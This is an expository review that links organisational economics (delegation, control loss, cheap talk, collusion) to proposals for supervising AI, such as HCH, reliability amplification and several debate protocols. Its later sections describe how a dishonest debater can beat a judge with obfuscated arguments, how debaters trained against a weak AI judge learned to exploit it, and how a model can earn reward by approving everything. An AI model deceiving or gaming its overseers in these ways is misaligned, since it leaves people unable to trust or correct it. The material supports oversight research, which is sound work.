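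Becker and Murphy (1992) argued that the cost of coordinating specialists, more often than the size of the market, limits how finely people divide labour. An organisation should keep dividing work until the gain from one more specialist no longer covers the added cost of coordination. For example, suppose *n* reviewers share 100 hours of reading and a coordinator then spends an hour on each reviewer. The job takes 100/*n* + *n* hours. Ten reviewers are the fastest team, finishing in 20 hours, while 50 reviewers need 52. If the coordinator works four times as fast, spending only 15 minutes per reviewer, the best team size only doubles, to 20, and the time falls to ten hours.

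Becker and Murphy assume people can divide work as finely as they like. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, keeps this assumption but adds that carelessly divided tasks overlap. He quotes a 1940 complaint about US government statistics, in which an electric utility had to report its payroll or number of employees to six federal offices on 12 different forms. In his model, a manager can reduce such overlaps by spending more time on coordination. If each of three rounds of delegation duplicates 10% of the work, the total grows by about a third.

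Patacconi finds that managers near the top should usually spend more time coordinating and have fewer direct subordinates, because an overlap created at the top affects everyone below. The same reasoning suggests that whoever first splits a hard question should take the most care. Patacconi's basic model includes only the downside of overlap, not the mistakes that a second reviewer of the same piece might catch.

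Designers of AI systems face the same trade-off. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) ask when the gains from using several specialised agents outweigh the extra failures from poor coordination. They describe two ways to divide a medical diagnosis among agents. Developers can give each agent a specialty and pool the opinions, or give each agent a step in a fixed workflow, which makes faults easier to trace.

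### Codes that work inside one unit

Specialists also save time by developing their own vocabulary. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) modelled this as a choice of code, in which each word stands for a set of possible problems. In Garicano and Prat's example, a salesman describes a client's problem to an engineer. The broader the salesman's word, the longer the engineer must search for the exact problem. A good code therefore has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems.

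Suppose there are four kinds of problem but only two words, and the engineer's search time equals the number of kinds that a word covers. In unit A, the first kind makes up 70% of cases and the others 10% each. The best code uses one word for the first kind and the other word for everything else, with an average search time of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6

Unit B has the same pattern, except that its most common problem is the fourth kind. With its own code, its average is also 1.6. If B's staff have to use A's code, the average rises to 2.8, because their most common problem falls under the vague word. The best shared code splits the four kinds into two pairs and gives both units an average of 2.

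A shared code is better when units often need to exchange work, while separate codes are better when exchanges are rare, the units face very different problems, or search costs are high. A third option is to employ a superior who translates between separate codes. If the translator's fixed cost is low enough, this is better than both alternatives over a middle range of search costs.

An aggregator who combines verdicts from biologists and security engineers has to do some translating. In the model, though, vague words only slow the listener down, because the listener knows how much each word covers and can always find the exact problem by searching. Readers of Anthropic's staff survey could not find out this way what people meant by its vague lowest option. The model also leaves out cases where two units unknowingly use the same word, such as "unlikely", to mean different things.

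Compact messages can make a single error more damaging. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) gives an example from von Neumann. A temperature of 80°C is 1010000 in binary, and getting the first digit wrong turns it into 16°C. If the sender instead transmits one pulse per degree and misses a pulse, the receiver gets 79°C.

Veetil uses simulations to extend the idea to organisations. Numbered agents start in a random order and have to line up correctly, but they sometimes misreport their numbers. A central coordinator who collects every number can place everyone in one step, but each misreport puts one agent in the wrong place and may displace another. If neighbours compare numbers and swap places instead, the process takes far longer, but misreports disrupt it less. Part of this advantage comes from giving neighbours up to 1,000 rounds to undo a bad swap,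 while the coordinator asks everyone only once. A coordinator who asked three times might close some of the gap.

### Passing hard cases up

Garicano (2000) modelled organisations in which workers deal with common problems and pass the rest to experts. With all problems ranked from the most common to the rarest, a worker who has learned the list as far as point *z* solves a share *F*(*z*) of cases and passes up the remaining 1 − *F*(*z*). Each question takes a fraction *h* of the expert's working day, whether or not the expert knows the answer.

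If each of *n* workers meets one problem a day, the expert receives *n*[1 − *F*(*z*)] questions and spends *nh*[1 − *F*(*z*)] of the day on them. The expert is fully occupied when this equals 1, so the span is

*n* = 1 / (*h*[1 − *F*(*z*)])

Suppose each worker handles one case a day, and answering a question takes an expert a tenth of a day. If workers solve 80% of cases themselves, one expert can support 50 workers. If they solve 90%, the expert can support 100, and if they solve 50%, 20. Better workers therefore let an expert support a larger team, even though the expert is no faster.

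If the expert can solve 98% of all cases, the 50 workers and their expert solve 49 problems a day. The same 51 people working separately, each with a worker's knowledge, would solve about 41. The expert also has reason to learn to solve rarer problems. A person working alone learns to solve a kind of problem only if it comes up often enough to justify the effort, but for an expert with 50 workers, the effort can be worthwhile even if the problem is 50 times rarer.

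With more levels, the organisation forms a pyramid. Suppose 10,000 reviewers can settle 80% of all cases, a second level can settle 95% and a third 99%. The second level then needs 200 people, the third needs 50, and a fourth level for the last 1% needs ten. This structure is attractive for a large review because 260 experts can support 10,000 weaker reviewers, and the rarest experts see only the hardest cases.

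All of this depends on workers knowing when a problem is too hard for them. In Garicano's model they either solve a problem or pass it up, and never return a wrong answer that they believe is right. Suppose we extend the formula to workers who fail to recognise a quarter of the problems that are beyond them and answer those wrongly. They now pass up 15% of cases instead of 20%, so the expert can support 67 workers instead of 50. The organisation appears more productive, but it now issues more than three wrong answers a day that nobody questions.

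Too much caution is also a problem, though the expert can at least see it. If workers recognise every hard problem but also send the expert a tenth of the problems they could have solved, the expert's span falls from 50 to about 36.

The expert could look for hidden errors by sampling answers that workers did not pass up to the expert. Suppose each check takes a tenth of a day, as a question does, and always reveals a mistake if there is one. Checking one in ten of these answers cuts the span from 67 to 43 and still misses nine-tenths of the hidden errors. Checking all of them cuts the span to 10, so the span of 67 was possible only because the expert never looked at most of the work.

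A subtle flaw in a difficult argument looks like sound reasoning to a reviewer who cannot detect it, so the reviewer has no reason to ask for help. Self-reported confidence helps sort cases only if reviewers are less confident when they are wrong.

### What changes with AI

In Garicano's model, technology that makes it easier to ask an expert leads workers to learn less and ask more often, while technology that makes it easier to acquire knowledge leads them to learn more and ask less. Garicano and Prat say this is consistent with plant-level data from several countries, which Bloom and colleagues analysed in 2009. An AI tool could have either effect, depending on whether people use it to solve problems themselves or to pass questions up to experts more efficiently.

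Recent models include AI in the hierarchy, and some have begun to guide experiments with organisations of AI agents. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) reports that Ide and Talamàs (2025) let AI change the knowledge hierarchy but keep the cost of communication separate. Farach also reports that Xu and colleagues (2026) find that spans of control first shrink and later grow.

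Under Garicano's formula, AI could shrink spans. Suppose AI solves the most common 60% of problems, and workers who could solve 80% of all problems now see only the remaining 40%. They can solve half of these, so the share they pass up rises from 20% to 50%, and the expert's span falls from 50 workers to 20. The organisation still handles 50 problems a day, because AI solves 30 of them before they reach a worker. The expert still answers ten questions a day and remains the bottleneck.

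AI might also make it cheaper to check answers. If it cut the time per answer from a tenth of a day to a hundredth, an expert could check everything that 100 workers produced. Whether such savings can continue is the subject of Farach's model. He divides the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up into a part that AI can reduce and a floor *f* that it cannot. The floor represents important decisions whose alternatives nobody can cheaply try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. If AI divides the reducible part by *k*, the manager's span is

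1 / (*f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/*k*)

where *c*₀ is the original cost per subordinate. Without a floor, the span grows without limit as AI improves. With one, it can never exceed 1/*f*.

For example, suppose each subordinate takes up 10% of a manager's time, and AI can't reduce this below 2%. The span starts at ten. If AI reduces the other 8% by a factor of ten, the span rises to 36, and at a factor of 100 it reaches 48. The span can't exceed 50, so an organisation of 10,000 people could go from four layers of management to three, but not to two.

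Only work that must be repeated for each subordinate limits the span in this way. One final decision about the whole question takes a person a fixed amount of time however many reviewers contribute, but the time needed to judge whether each reviewer's answer is sound grows with the number of reviewers. Dividing a question helps least when reviewers return their answers in a form that only an expert can check.

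Farach assumes the floor rather than estimating it. He cites a test by Pan and colleagues (2026) of how well AI models choose between ways of continuing a piece of work. The models were right 62% of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but 21% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Farach acknowledges that the test does not measure how much of a manager's attention such decisions need.

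## Theory: what is lost when decisions are delegated

A manager who delegates work gives up some control over it. Subordinates may misunderstand what the manager wants, work less hard than the manager would, or pursue aims of their own. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that these losses of control multiply from level to level and so limit how large a firm can grow.

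### Control loss

If each level carries out a fraction *a* of what the level above intended, *k* levels carry out *a*^*k* of the original intention. At 90% per level, three levels carry out 73%, five 59% and ten 35%. The arithmetic is the same as for a chain of 100 steps, but here *a* is the share of the intention that survives, not the chance that all of it does.

Each new level also brings in more workers, so a firm can gain from growing even as it loses effectiveness. The results below come from Williamson's model with *a* = 0.9. They assume that each manager has ten subordinates, pay doubles with each step up the hierarchy, and a production worker who followed the owner's intentions perfectly would earn the firm twice the basic wage.

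| Levels of delegation | Production workers | Intention carried out | Profit, in basic wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 38 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 210 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 626 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | −6,894 |

Profit per worker falls from the start, but total profit rises until the fifth level, where the average worker no longer covers the cost of wages and management.

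Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that Williamson assumed the loss per level and did not derive it. His assumption came partly from psychology experiments in which people passed information along a chain. Much of the information was lost along the way, though each person believed they had passed on everything important.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, modelled supervision and found that the loss need not build up from level to level. Supervisors check on people at unpredictable moments, and the owner docks the pay of anyone caught idling. Suppose an owner who works full time can watch ten workers and keep each working 90% of the time. If the owner hires supervisors, they will also work 90% of the time, so each should watch nine people instead of ten. Everyone at the next level then faces the same risk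 of getting caught and works just as hard. However many levels the owner adds, production workers still work 90% of the time, and the firm can grow without limit if a single layer of supervision is profitable enough.

The result reverses if people know when someone is watching. They then work only while watched, so each hour of work takes an hour of supervision. An owner with eight hours a day can get at most eight hours of work in total from the supervisors, who can then get at most eight from the workers.

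Some later models bring the limit back. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, derive it from managers who profit by knowing more than the owner about what the firm can do. In Yingyi Qian's 1994 model, the firm's output depends on the effort of every level multiplied together, so losses compound as they do in Williamson's model. Mookherjee objects that the managers in Qian's model only supervise, so it is unclear why their effort should affect output directly. In a tree of reviewers, the aggregator's effort does affect output directly, because an aggregator who skims the reports damages the final answer however carefully the reviewers worked. Williamson's arithmetic therefore probably describes combining answers better than supervising workers.

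### What a biased expert can report

A superior who can't examine a question has to ask an expert who can. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies what happens when the expert wants a somewhat different decision than the superior does. Economists call this cheap talk, because the expert can send any message without penalty and the superior cannot verify it.

Suppose a reviewer knows how serious a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The decision maker wants the response to match the seriousness *x*, while the reviewer wants a response of *x* + *b*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual response and the one it prefers. The reviewer can't credibly report an exact figure. If the decision maker believed the report, the reviewer would overstate the seriousness by *b*, and if the decision maker subtracted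 *b* to correct for this, the reviewer would overstate it by more.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the reviewer can in effect report only which of several ranges *x* falls in. The decision maker then responds with the midpoint of that range. At the boundary between two ranges, the reviewer must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or else would shade the report. If the boundaries are *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, this means that *t*ᵢ + *b* lies halfway between the midpoints on either side:

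*t*ᵢ + *b* = (*t*ᵢ₋₁ + 2*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/4

Rearranging shows that each range is longer than the one before it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges, these increments add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The ranges must fit between 0 and 1 with some length left for the first one, so the number of usable messages is the largest *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

A bias of *b* = 1/20 allows three messages, because the left side of the inequality is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. On a scale of 0 to 100, this reviewer wants a response five points too strong and can say "below 13", "13 to 47" or "above 47". The decision maker responds to these with about 7, 30 and 73, respectively. A bias of one point allows seven messages, and a bias of 25 points or more allows only one, which conveys nothing.

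The ranges are widest for the most serious flaws, where the reviewer's warnings are least credible. A reviewer who always wants a stronger response can convincingly say that a flaw is minor, but can't credibly distinguish a bad flaw from a terrible one. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, the decision maker does better as the two sides' preferences move closer together. Even a small conflict can do a lot of harm in a long line of reviewers, because by Hellman and Cover's formula the line needs more than a yes or no from each member to do much better than one person.

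### Handing over the decision

The decision maker could also let the expert decide. In the example with a bias of five points, the response would then always be five points too strong. If the decision maker instead asks the expert for a report and then decides, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 13 points, because the report is coarse. If the decision maker has no information, the typical error is 29 points.

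Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing the decision to the expert is better than asking for a report, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. In the example, the limit is a bias of about 29 points, and the expert's reports are already useless at that bias, so asking for a report is never the best choice. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

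Partial delegation can help too. Alonso (2009) found in *Strategic control and strategic communication* that giving an expert control over one of two activities can improve the expert's communication if the activities complement each other, but makes it worse if they are substitutes.

Limited communication is a reason to delegate even when superiors believe what experts tell them. Someone close to the work can respond to details that a short report leaves out. Mookherjee describes delegation as a trade-off between flexibility and loss of control. In models he developed with Nahum Melumad and Stefan Reichelstein, delegation works better than centralised decisions whenever messages are limited, provided the superior can monitor certain things, such as what the subordinate pays others for their part of the work. Without that monitoring, centralised decisions can be better. An organisation that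 lets local reviewers decide therefore still needs some record of how they reached their decisions.

Superiors often give up control without meaning to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a superior who has studied the options chooses the best one, but a superior who hasn't had time to study them approves whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be much worse.

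Suppose a superior has time to understand 20% of cases and the subordinate independently understands 90%. In 72% of cases the superior approves the subordinate's choice without understanding the case, though the organisation chart would suggest that the superior decides everything. If the subordinate's choice is worth 70% as much to the superior as the best option, the superior obtains about 70% of the attainable value overall.

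Overload and urgency make this more common. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who become involved only when the finished thesis arrives, and by then usually have little choice but to accept it. A final reviewer who first sees a large safety assessment the day before a product's release is in much the same position.

Overload has one advantage. An overloaded superior overrules fewer recommendations, which gives subordinates more reason to investigate carefully. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and closer checks improve behaviour. Reviewers may need both close checks and some freedom. Checks can ensure that they run every test on a list, but frequent overruling may discourage them from looking for flaws that aren't on it.

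A superior's formal authority can also reduce communication. If their interests differ enough, a subordinate may withhold information that would help the superior take over the decision, but would share it if given the right to decide.

### Paying reviewers to look

An organisation can check its reviewers by hiring supervisors, but the supervisors may side with the people they supervise. Jean Tirole modelled this in 1986 with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether a job is easy or hard, and when it is easy the owner must pay extra to stop the worker from pretending it is hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that a job is easy, and can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If the supervisor reports the proof, the owner saves the extra payment.

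If hiding the proof is worth 100 to the worker, the worker will offer the supervisor up to 100 to keep quiet. The owner can prevent this with a bonus of 100 for producing the proof. If proof turns up in 30% of cases, the bonus costs 30 on average, and the owner can reduce the supervisor's salary by 30. According to Mookherjee, preventing collusion therefore costs nothing when the supervisor doesn't mind an uneven income. Most people do mind, so the owner has to pay them extra for the risk. The owner also gives the worker weaker incentives so that there is less to hide, and the worker then produces less. Other models in the survey add outside auditors to cross-check internal ones, or let workers report on themselves in return for not being supervised.

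More layers of oversight can increase effort, depending on what the overseers know. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models overseers who each decide whether to spend resources on an investigation and then whether to keep or fire the person below. Adding a second overseer can help by giving the first a reason to reward effort and not just good luck. Further overseers can help as long as the highest one is still uncertain enough about the outcome to investigate. If overseers see whether a policy succeeded before deciding whether to investigate, none of them does, because each can protect their own job by judging the result alone. For a review, this suggests collecting each person's judgement before they learn the final verdict.

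People who oversee a reliable AI system spend nearly all their effort confirming correct answers, so an organisation has to pay them more to stay careful as mistakes become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or drop human oversight and accept occasional failures.

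Suppose an AI system makes an error with probability *p*. A careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $1 and catches any error, while a lazy reviewer submits the AI's answer unchanged. If the organisation pays *R* for each correct answer, checking raises the reviewer's expected pay by *pR*. The reviewer therefore checks only if

*R* ≥ $1/*p*

The organisation has to pay $10 per correct answer when one answer in ten is wrong, $100 when one in 100 is wrong, and $1,000 when one in 1,000 is wrong, although the check is no harder.

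Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved more generally that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem. A more elaborate scheme of this kind may slow the growth in cost. Spot checks on questions with known answers don't avoid the problem either, because the AI gets nearly all of those right too. Neither does paying reviewers for agreeing with each other.

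Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors in some of the AI's answers. If 5% of answers contain a planted error and the reviewer earns $20 for correcting one, a careful check earns $1 on average, however reliable the AI normally is. The bonuses cost the organisation an average of $1 per answer. As in Calvo and Wellisz's model, the incentive depends on people not knowing when the organisation is testing them. It also depends on which errors the organisation can plant, because reviewers may become very good at finding familiar mistakes and still miss a kind that nobody thought to include.

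Another approach is to give people only the cases where the AI is uncertain. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they identified was to automate those cases and show people the AI's prediction for the rest. This saves effort, but nobody then checks the AI's confident predictions for errors.

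AI reviewers don't need wages, but training could create a similar problem. If developers reward a model for correct verdicts and only one item in 1,000 contains a flaw, a model that approves everything earns 99.9% of the possible reward.

### Reviewers who share a goal

HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, should have no bribery or departmental politics. In a 2022 debate about whether it would avoid the other problems of organisations, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a deliberately one-sided post that people are bad at dividing up intellectual problems and that HCH would inherit this weakness. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is scarce and good interfaces between people are hard to build.

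Wentworth cited Ought's experiments, in which people working in short shifts made little cumulative progress on programming problems, but relied more on examples from ordinary business. In one, a business owner who knows what the business needs but knows no law hires a lawyer to write a contract. Both want a good contract, yet Wentworth expected an owner with legal training to write a better one alone. For centuries, companies have had strong financial reasons to get better at delegating work they lack the expertise to do, but Wentworth saw no good general solution.

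Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, including production lines and much of what competitive markets do. But a scheme for aligning AI has to divide many subproblems, and failing on one that matters could spoil the result. This argument is strongest if every piece is essential and nobody can recognise a bad division and try again.

An engineer who joined the discussion said that ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlapped heavily. A problem with a laser might be best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by noticing that the customer needed something different. The engineer expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail, because none of them would know enough to notice such connections. Sharing a goal does not prevent this loss of context.

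Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, replied that Wentworth was relying too heavily on human institutions. Economic models that explain why firms exist, or why markets are inefficient, depend on people having different interests. Wei Dai argued that without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear.

The models of delegation largely support this. When *b* is zero, an expert can usefully send an unlimited number of different messages. A superior loses little by approving a proposal unread if the subordinate wants exactly the same thing. Collusion then has no purpose, and a reviewer who cares as much as the organisation about a missed error doesn't need a bonus to look for it. But Williamson's loss can arise from garbled messages alone. Radner, and Bolton and Dewatripont, also modelled people who all share one goal and still found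 delays and time lost to reading, so Wei Dai's claim doesn't hold for economic theory as a whole.

Wei Dai's further answer to such problems was that HCH has unlimited free labour. More labour can solve a shortage of reading time, but it is less clear how it would help when a worker leaves out a fact without realising that it matters, since nobody higher up knows to ask for it.

Wentworth's main reply was about credit assignment, the problem of working out which contributions made a result better or worse. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, because people exaggerate their own contributions. Wentworth argued that it is at least as much an information problem, having seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly weren't trying to claim undue credit.

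Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This greatly reduced the negotiating. Even honest residents had needed long discussions to work out how much their choices affected everyone else, and now they could use the price instead. A worker deep in the HCH tree would need some equivalent way to learn how much a subquestion matters.

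Wei Dai accepted that honest people face this problem, but noted that conflicting interests make it worse, because people then distort the prices too. Human organisations usually have both problems, so their failures don't show how much of the first problem would remain if everyone shared a goal.

Wentworth also argued that persuasive messages would spread through HCH whether or not they were true. A worker far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and send back an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the argument is compelling enough, each reader passes it up the tree, and may do so sincerely.

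Suppose, as a simple model, that one in 1,000 reports at the bottom of the tree is false but unusually persuasive. Each reader chooses one of many reports to pass to the next level, and is twice as likely to choose a persuasive false report as any other. The odds that the chosen report is false then double at every level. The chance is still under 1% after three levels, but about one half after ten. If readers can instead tell that something is wrong, and are half as likely to choose such a report, the odds halve at every level.

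The danger therefore depends on whether true reports are more convincing than false ones to a reader with little time and context. Real trees of reviewers combine many answers instead of choosing one, which may reduce the effect of a bad report. External checks would help more, because a failed experiment or program can expose a false claim that sounds right. Wentworth was much more optimistic about a version of HCH whose members could run experiments.

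Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that copies of one AI model had an advantage over human organisations, because developers could work out a detailed procedure for cooperation once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee separately. Wentworth accepted this, but replied that if HCH's success depends on such procedures, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people first.

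## Theory: decomposition in proposals for supervising AI

Iterated amplification makes a model more capable by combining answers from many copies of it, but each round also adds more chances for mistakes. If a combined answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being badly wrong, the answer is badly wrong almost 10% of the time. The next model learns from such answers, so a few more rounds could make failure nearly certain. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, based on different assumptions about how a single judgement goes wrong.

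### Voting between rounds

In 2016 Christiano proposed an extra step he called reliability amplification. The developers consult three copies of the model instead of one. The copies discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and each then approves the proposals it finds acceptable. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

Suppose each of three copies fails independently with a small probability ε, and two sound copies always outvote a faulty one. The vote then fails only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about 3ε². An answer that combines ten such votes has an error rate of about 30ε², which is lower than ε if ε is below about 1/30. Starting from 1%, one round of voting and combining lowers the error rate to 0.3%, and a second lowers it to 0.03%. Starting from 5%, the same two rounds raise it to 7% and then 13%.

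The sound copies also have to detect a bad proposal. If they accept one from a single faulty copy 5% of the time, voting lowers a 1% error rate only to about 0.18%, and combining ten answers raises it to 1.8%. Developers could add more votes, but that would leave the copies less time to work on the question itself.

Engineers use the same method to make computers reliable, but it is easier there because a calculation has one right answer. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies choose at random, and those with good answers can't agree, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. Plans with many steps are harder still, because once a vote has selected one copy's plan, the other copies may not understand it well enough to take over when that copy fails.

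Voting also relies on failures being random. On a question that most copies get wrong, voting makes failure more likely, as in Condorcet's theorem. Christiano treated making such questions harder to find as a separate problem, "security amplification". He thought that if reliability amplification worked badly, cascading failures could make the idea of building a powerful system from weak ones unworkable.

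### One path through the tree

Another approach is to make far fewer judgements. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, so if one gives a false answer, the other gains by pointing the judge to the mistake.

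For example, one system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for faults. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function's steps, and the critic disputes one of them, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can then check the version without reading the rest of the code.

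If every claim rests on ten subclaims, there are 10,000 subclaims four levels down. Reviewers with a 1% error rate who check them all will make about 100 mistakes. A debate follows one path down to a single subclaim, so a judge with the same error rate makes one decision and is wrong 1% of the time, however many subclaims there are.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other names a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more bits to check it. The calculation assumes that the debaters can solve any problem and that the judge never makes a mistake.

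A real judge's average error rate may be misleading, because a dishonest debater will steer towards questions that the judge tends to get wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments with a weak AI judge and stronger debaters. It concludes that, with current models and protocols, training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Learning to convince the judge of a correct solution also appeared much harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

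### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate also depends on the honest debater being able to find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that a conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong.

The simplest example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims, that there are none below some value X and that there are none above it. At least one subclaim is false, but the honest debater could identify it only by making progress on finding the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If the debate moves to one half of the range, the dishonest debater splits it again. After 20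 splits there are about a million ranges, and nearly all of them contain no factor, so the dishonest debater's claim about the range the judge checks is almost certainly true.

The same trick works without large numbers. Someone who wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe can pick a related statement with an even chance of being true, such as "the steel meets its specification". The argument then has two steps:

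1. The steel meets its specification.
2. If the steel meets its specification, the bridge is safe.

Since the bridge is unsafe, exactly one of these is false (in logic, an if-statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false). If nobody knows about the steel, nobody can tell which one. A slightly more elaborate version splits each step in two without adding another false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is false.

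Someone who checks these steps at random has to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. A judge with a 1% error rate would also raise about ten false alarms on a sound argument of the same length. The judge therefore can't tell the flawed argument from the sound one by checking steps, even though one conclusion is false and the other true.

Barnes and Christiano found in trials with people that this happens easily. Their work followed an OpenAI project in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators can get correct answers from experts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the project. Debaters argued about physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive, so the team screened for people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics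 question wrong.

The team then closed several loopholes. A structured format made it harder to evade questions. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, the team let opponents question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. But dishonest debaters could still construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question the team was studying. The honest arguments were also long. Trees that were less than half complete already had around 30 steps, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

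These trials show that the problem arises in ordinary language, but they don't show how often a dishonest debater would win. Barnes and Christiano reported no success rate, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They expected iterated amplification to have the same weakness, because a tree of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer may look just like a good one until someone unpacks all of it.

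### Writing out the whole argument

The replies to this problem restrict the arguments a debater may use. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater to write out every step in a form that a person could check. The opponent then only has to find a bad step in the finished text, and the judge checks that step. A debater who claimed that a huge number had no factors would have to write out a full proof instead of just asserting that each range contained none.

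A longer argument does not necessarily require more human judgement, but the debater has to produce the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer through a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to write down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who don't always give the same answer. In one of their examples, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because the study's method is flawed. The system must estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three-quarters. If the opponent objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate.

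Small errors in these estimates can add up. For example, if a result needs 100 independent "yes" judgements, lowering the chance of each from 100% to 99% lowers the result's probability from 100% to about 37%. The theorem therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than *x*, the result's probability changes by less than *Kx*. It establishes that the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², for the same reason that a poll needs 100 times as many respondents to cut its margin of error to a tenth. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, and a practical version would need far fewer.

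Sampling more people does not help when most people make the same mistake. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw in a dishonest argument. One system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

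If one of 1,024 steps is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each step a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The prover then can't point to a probability that is far off, so it gets almost no reward. If the estimator unfairly doubts an honest prover, it eventually has to contradict its earlier estimates or disagree with the human judge at the end. The prover is rewarded for exposing this, and the rewards grow at each level so that the last one outweighs any earlier losses.

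But the estimator can also defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting every step. To prevent this, an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the subclaims are connected. The argument is more robust when ρ is smaller.

If two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those (a sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, so *ρ* = 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* = 100.

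An honest prover who has only unstable arguments will lose, even if both systems know that the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because without it the protocol rejects good arguments but does not accept bad ones. They suggest having a computer check mathematical steps and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Stability was also hard to define correctly. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the three researchers who found and fixed it joined the paper as authors.

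*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee for each question. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not where the flaw is.

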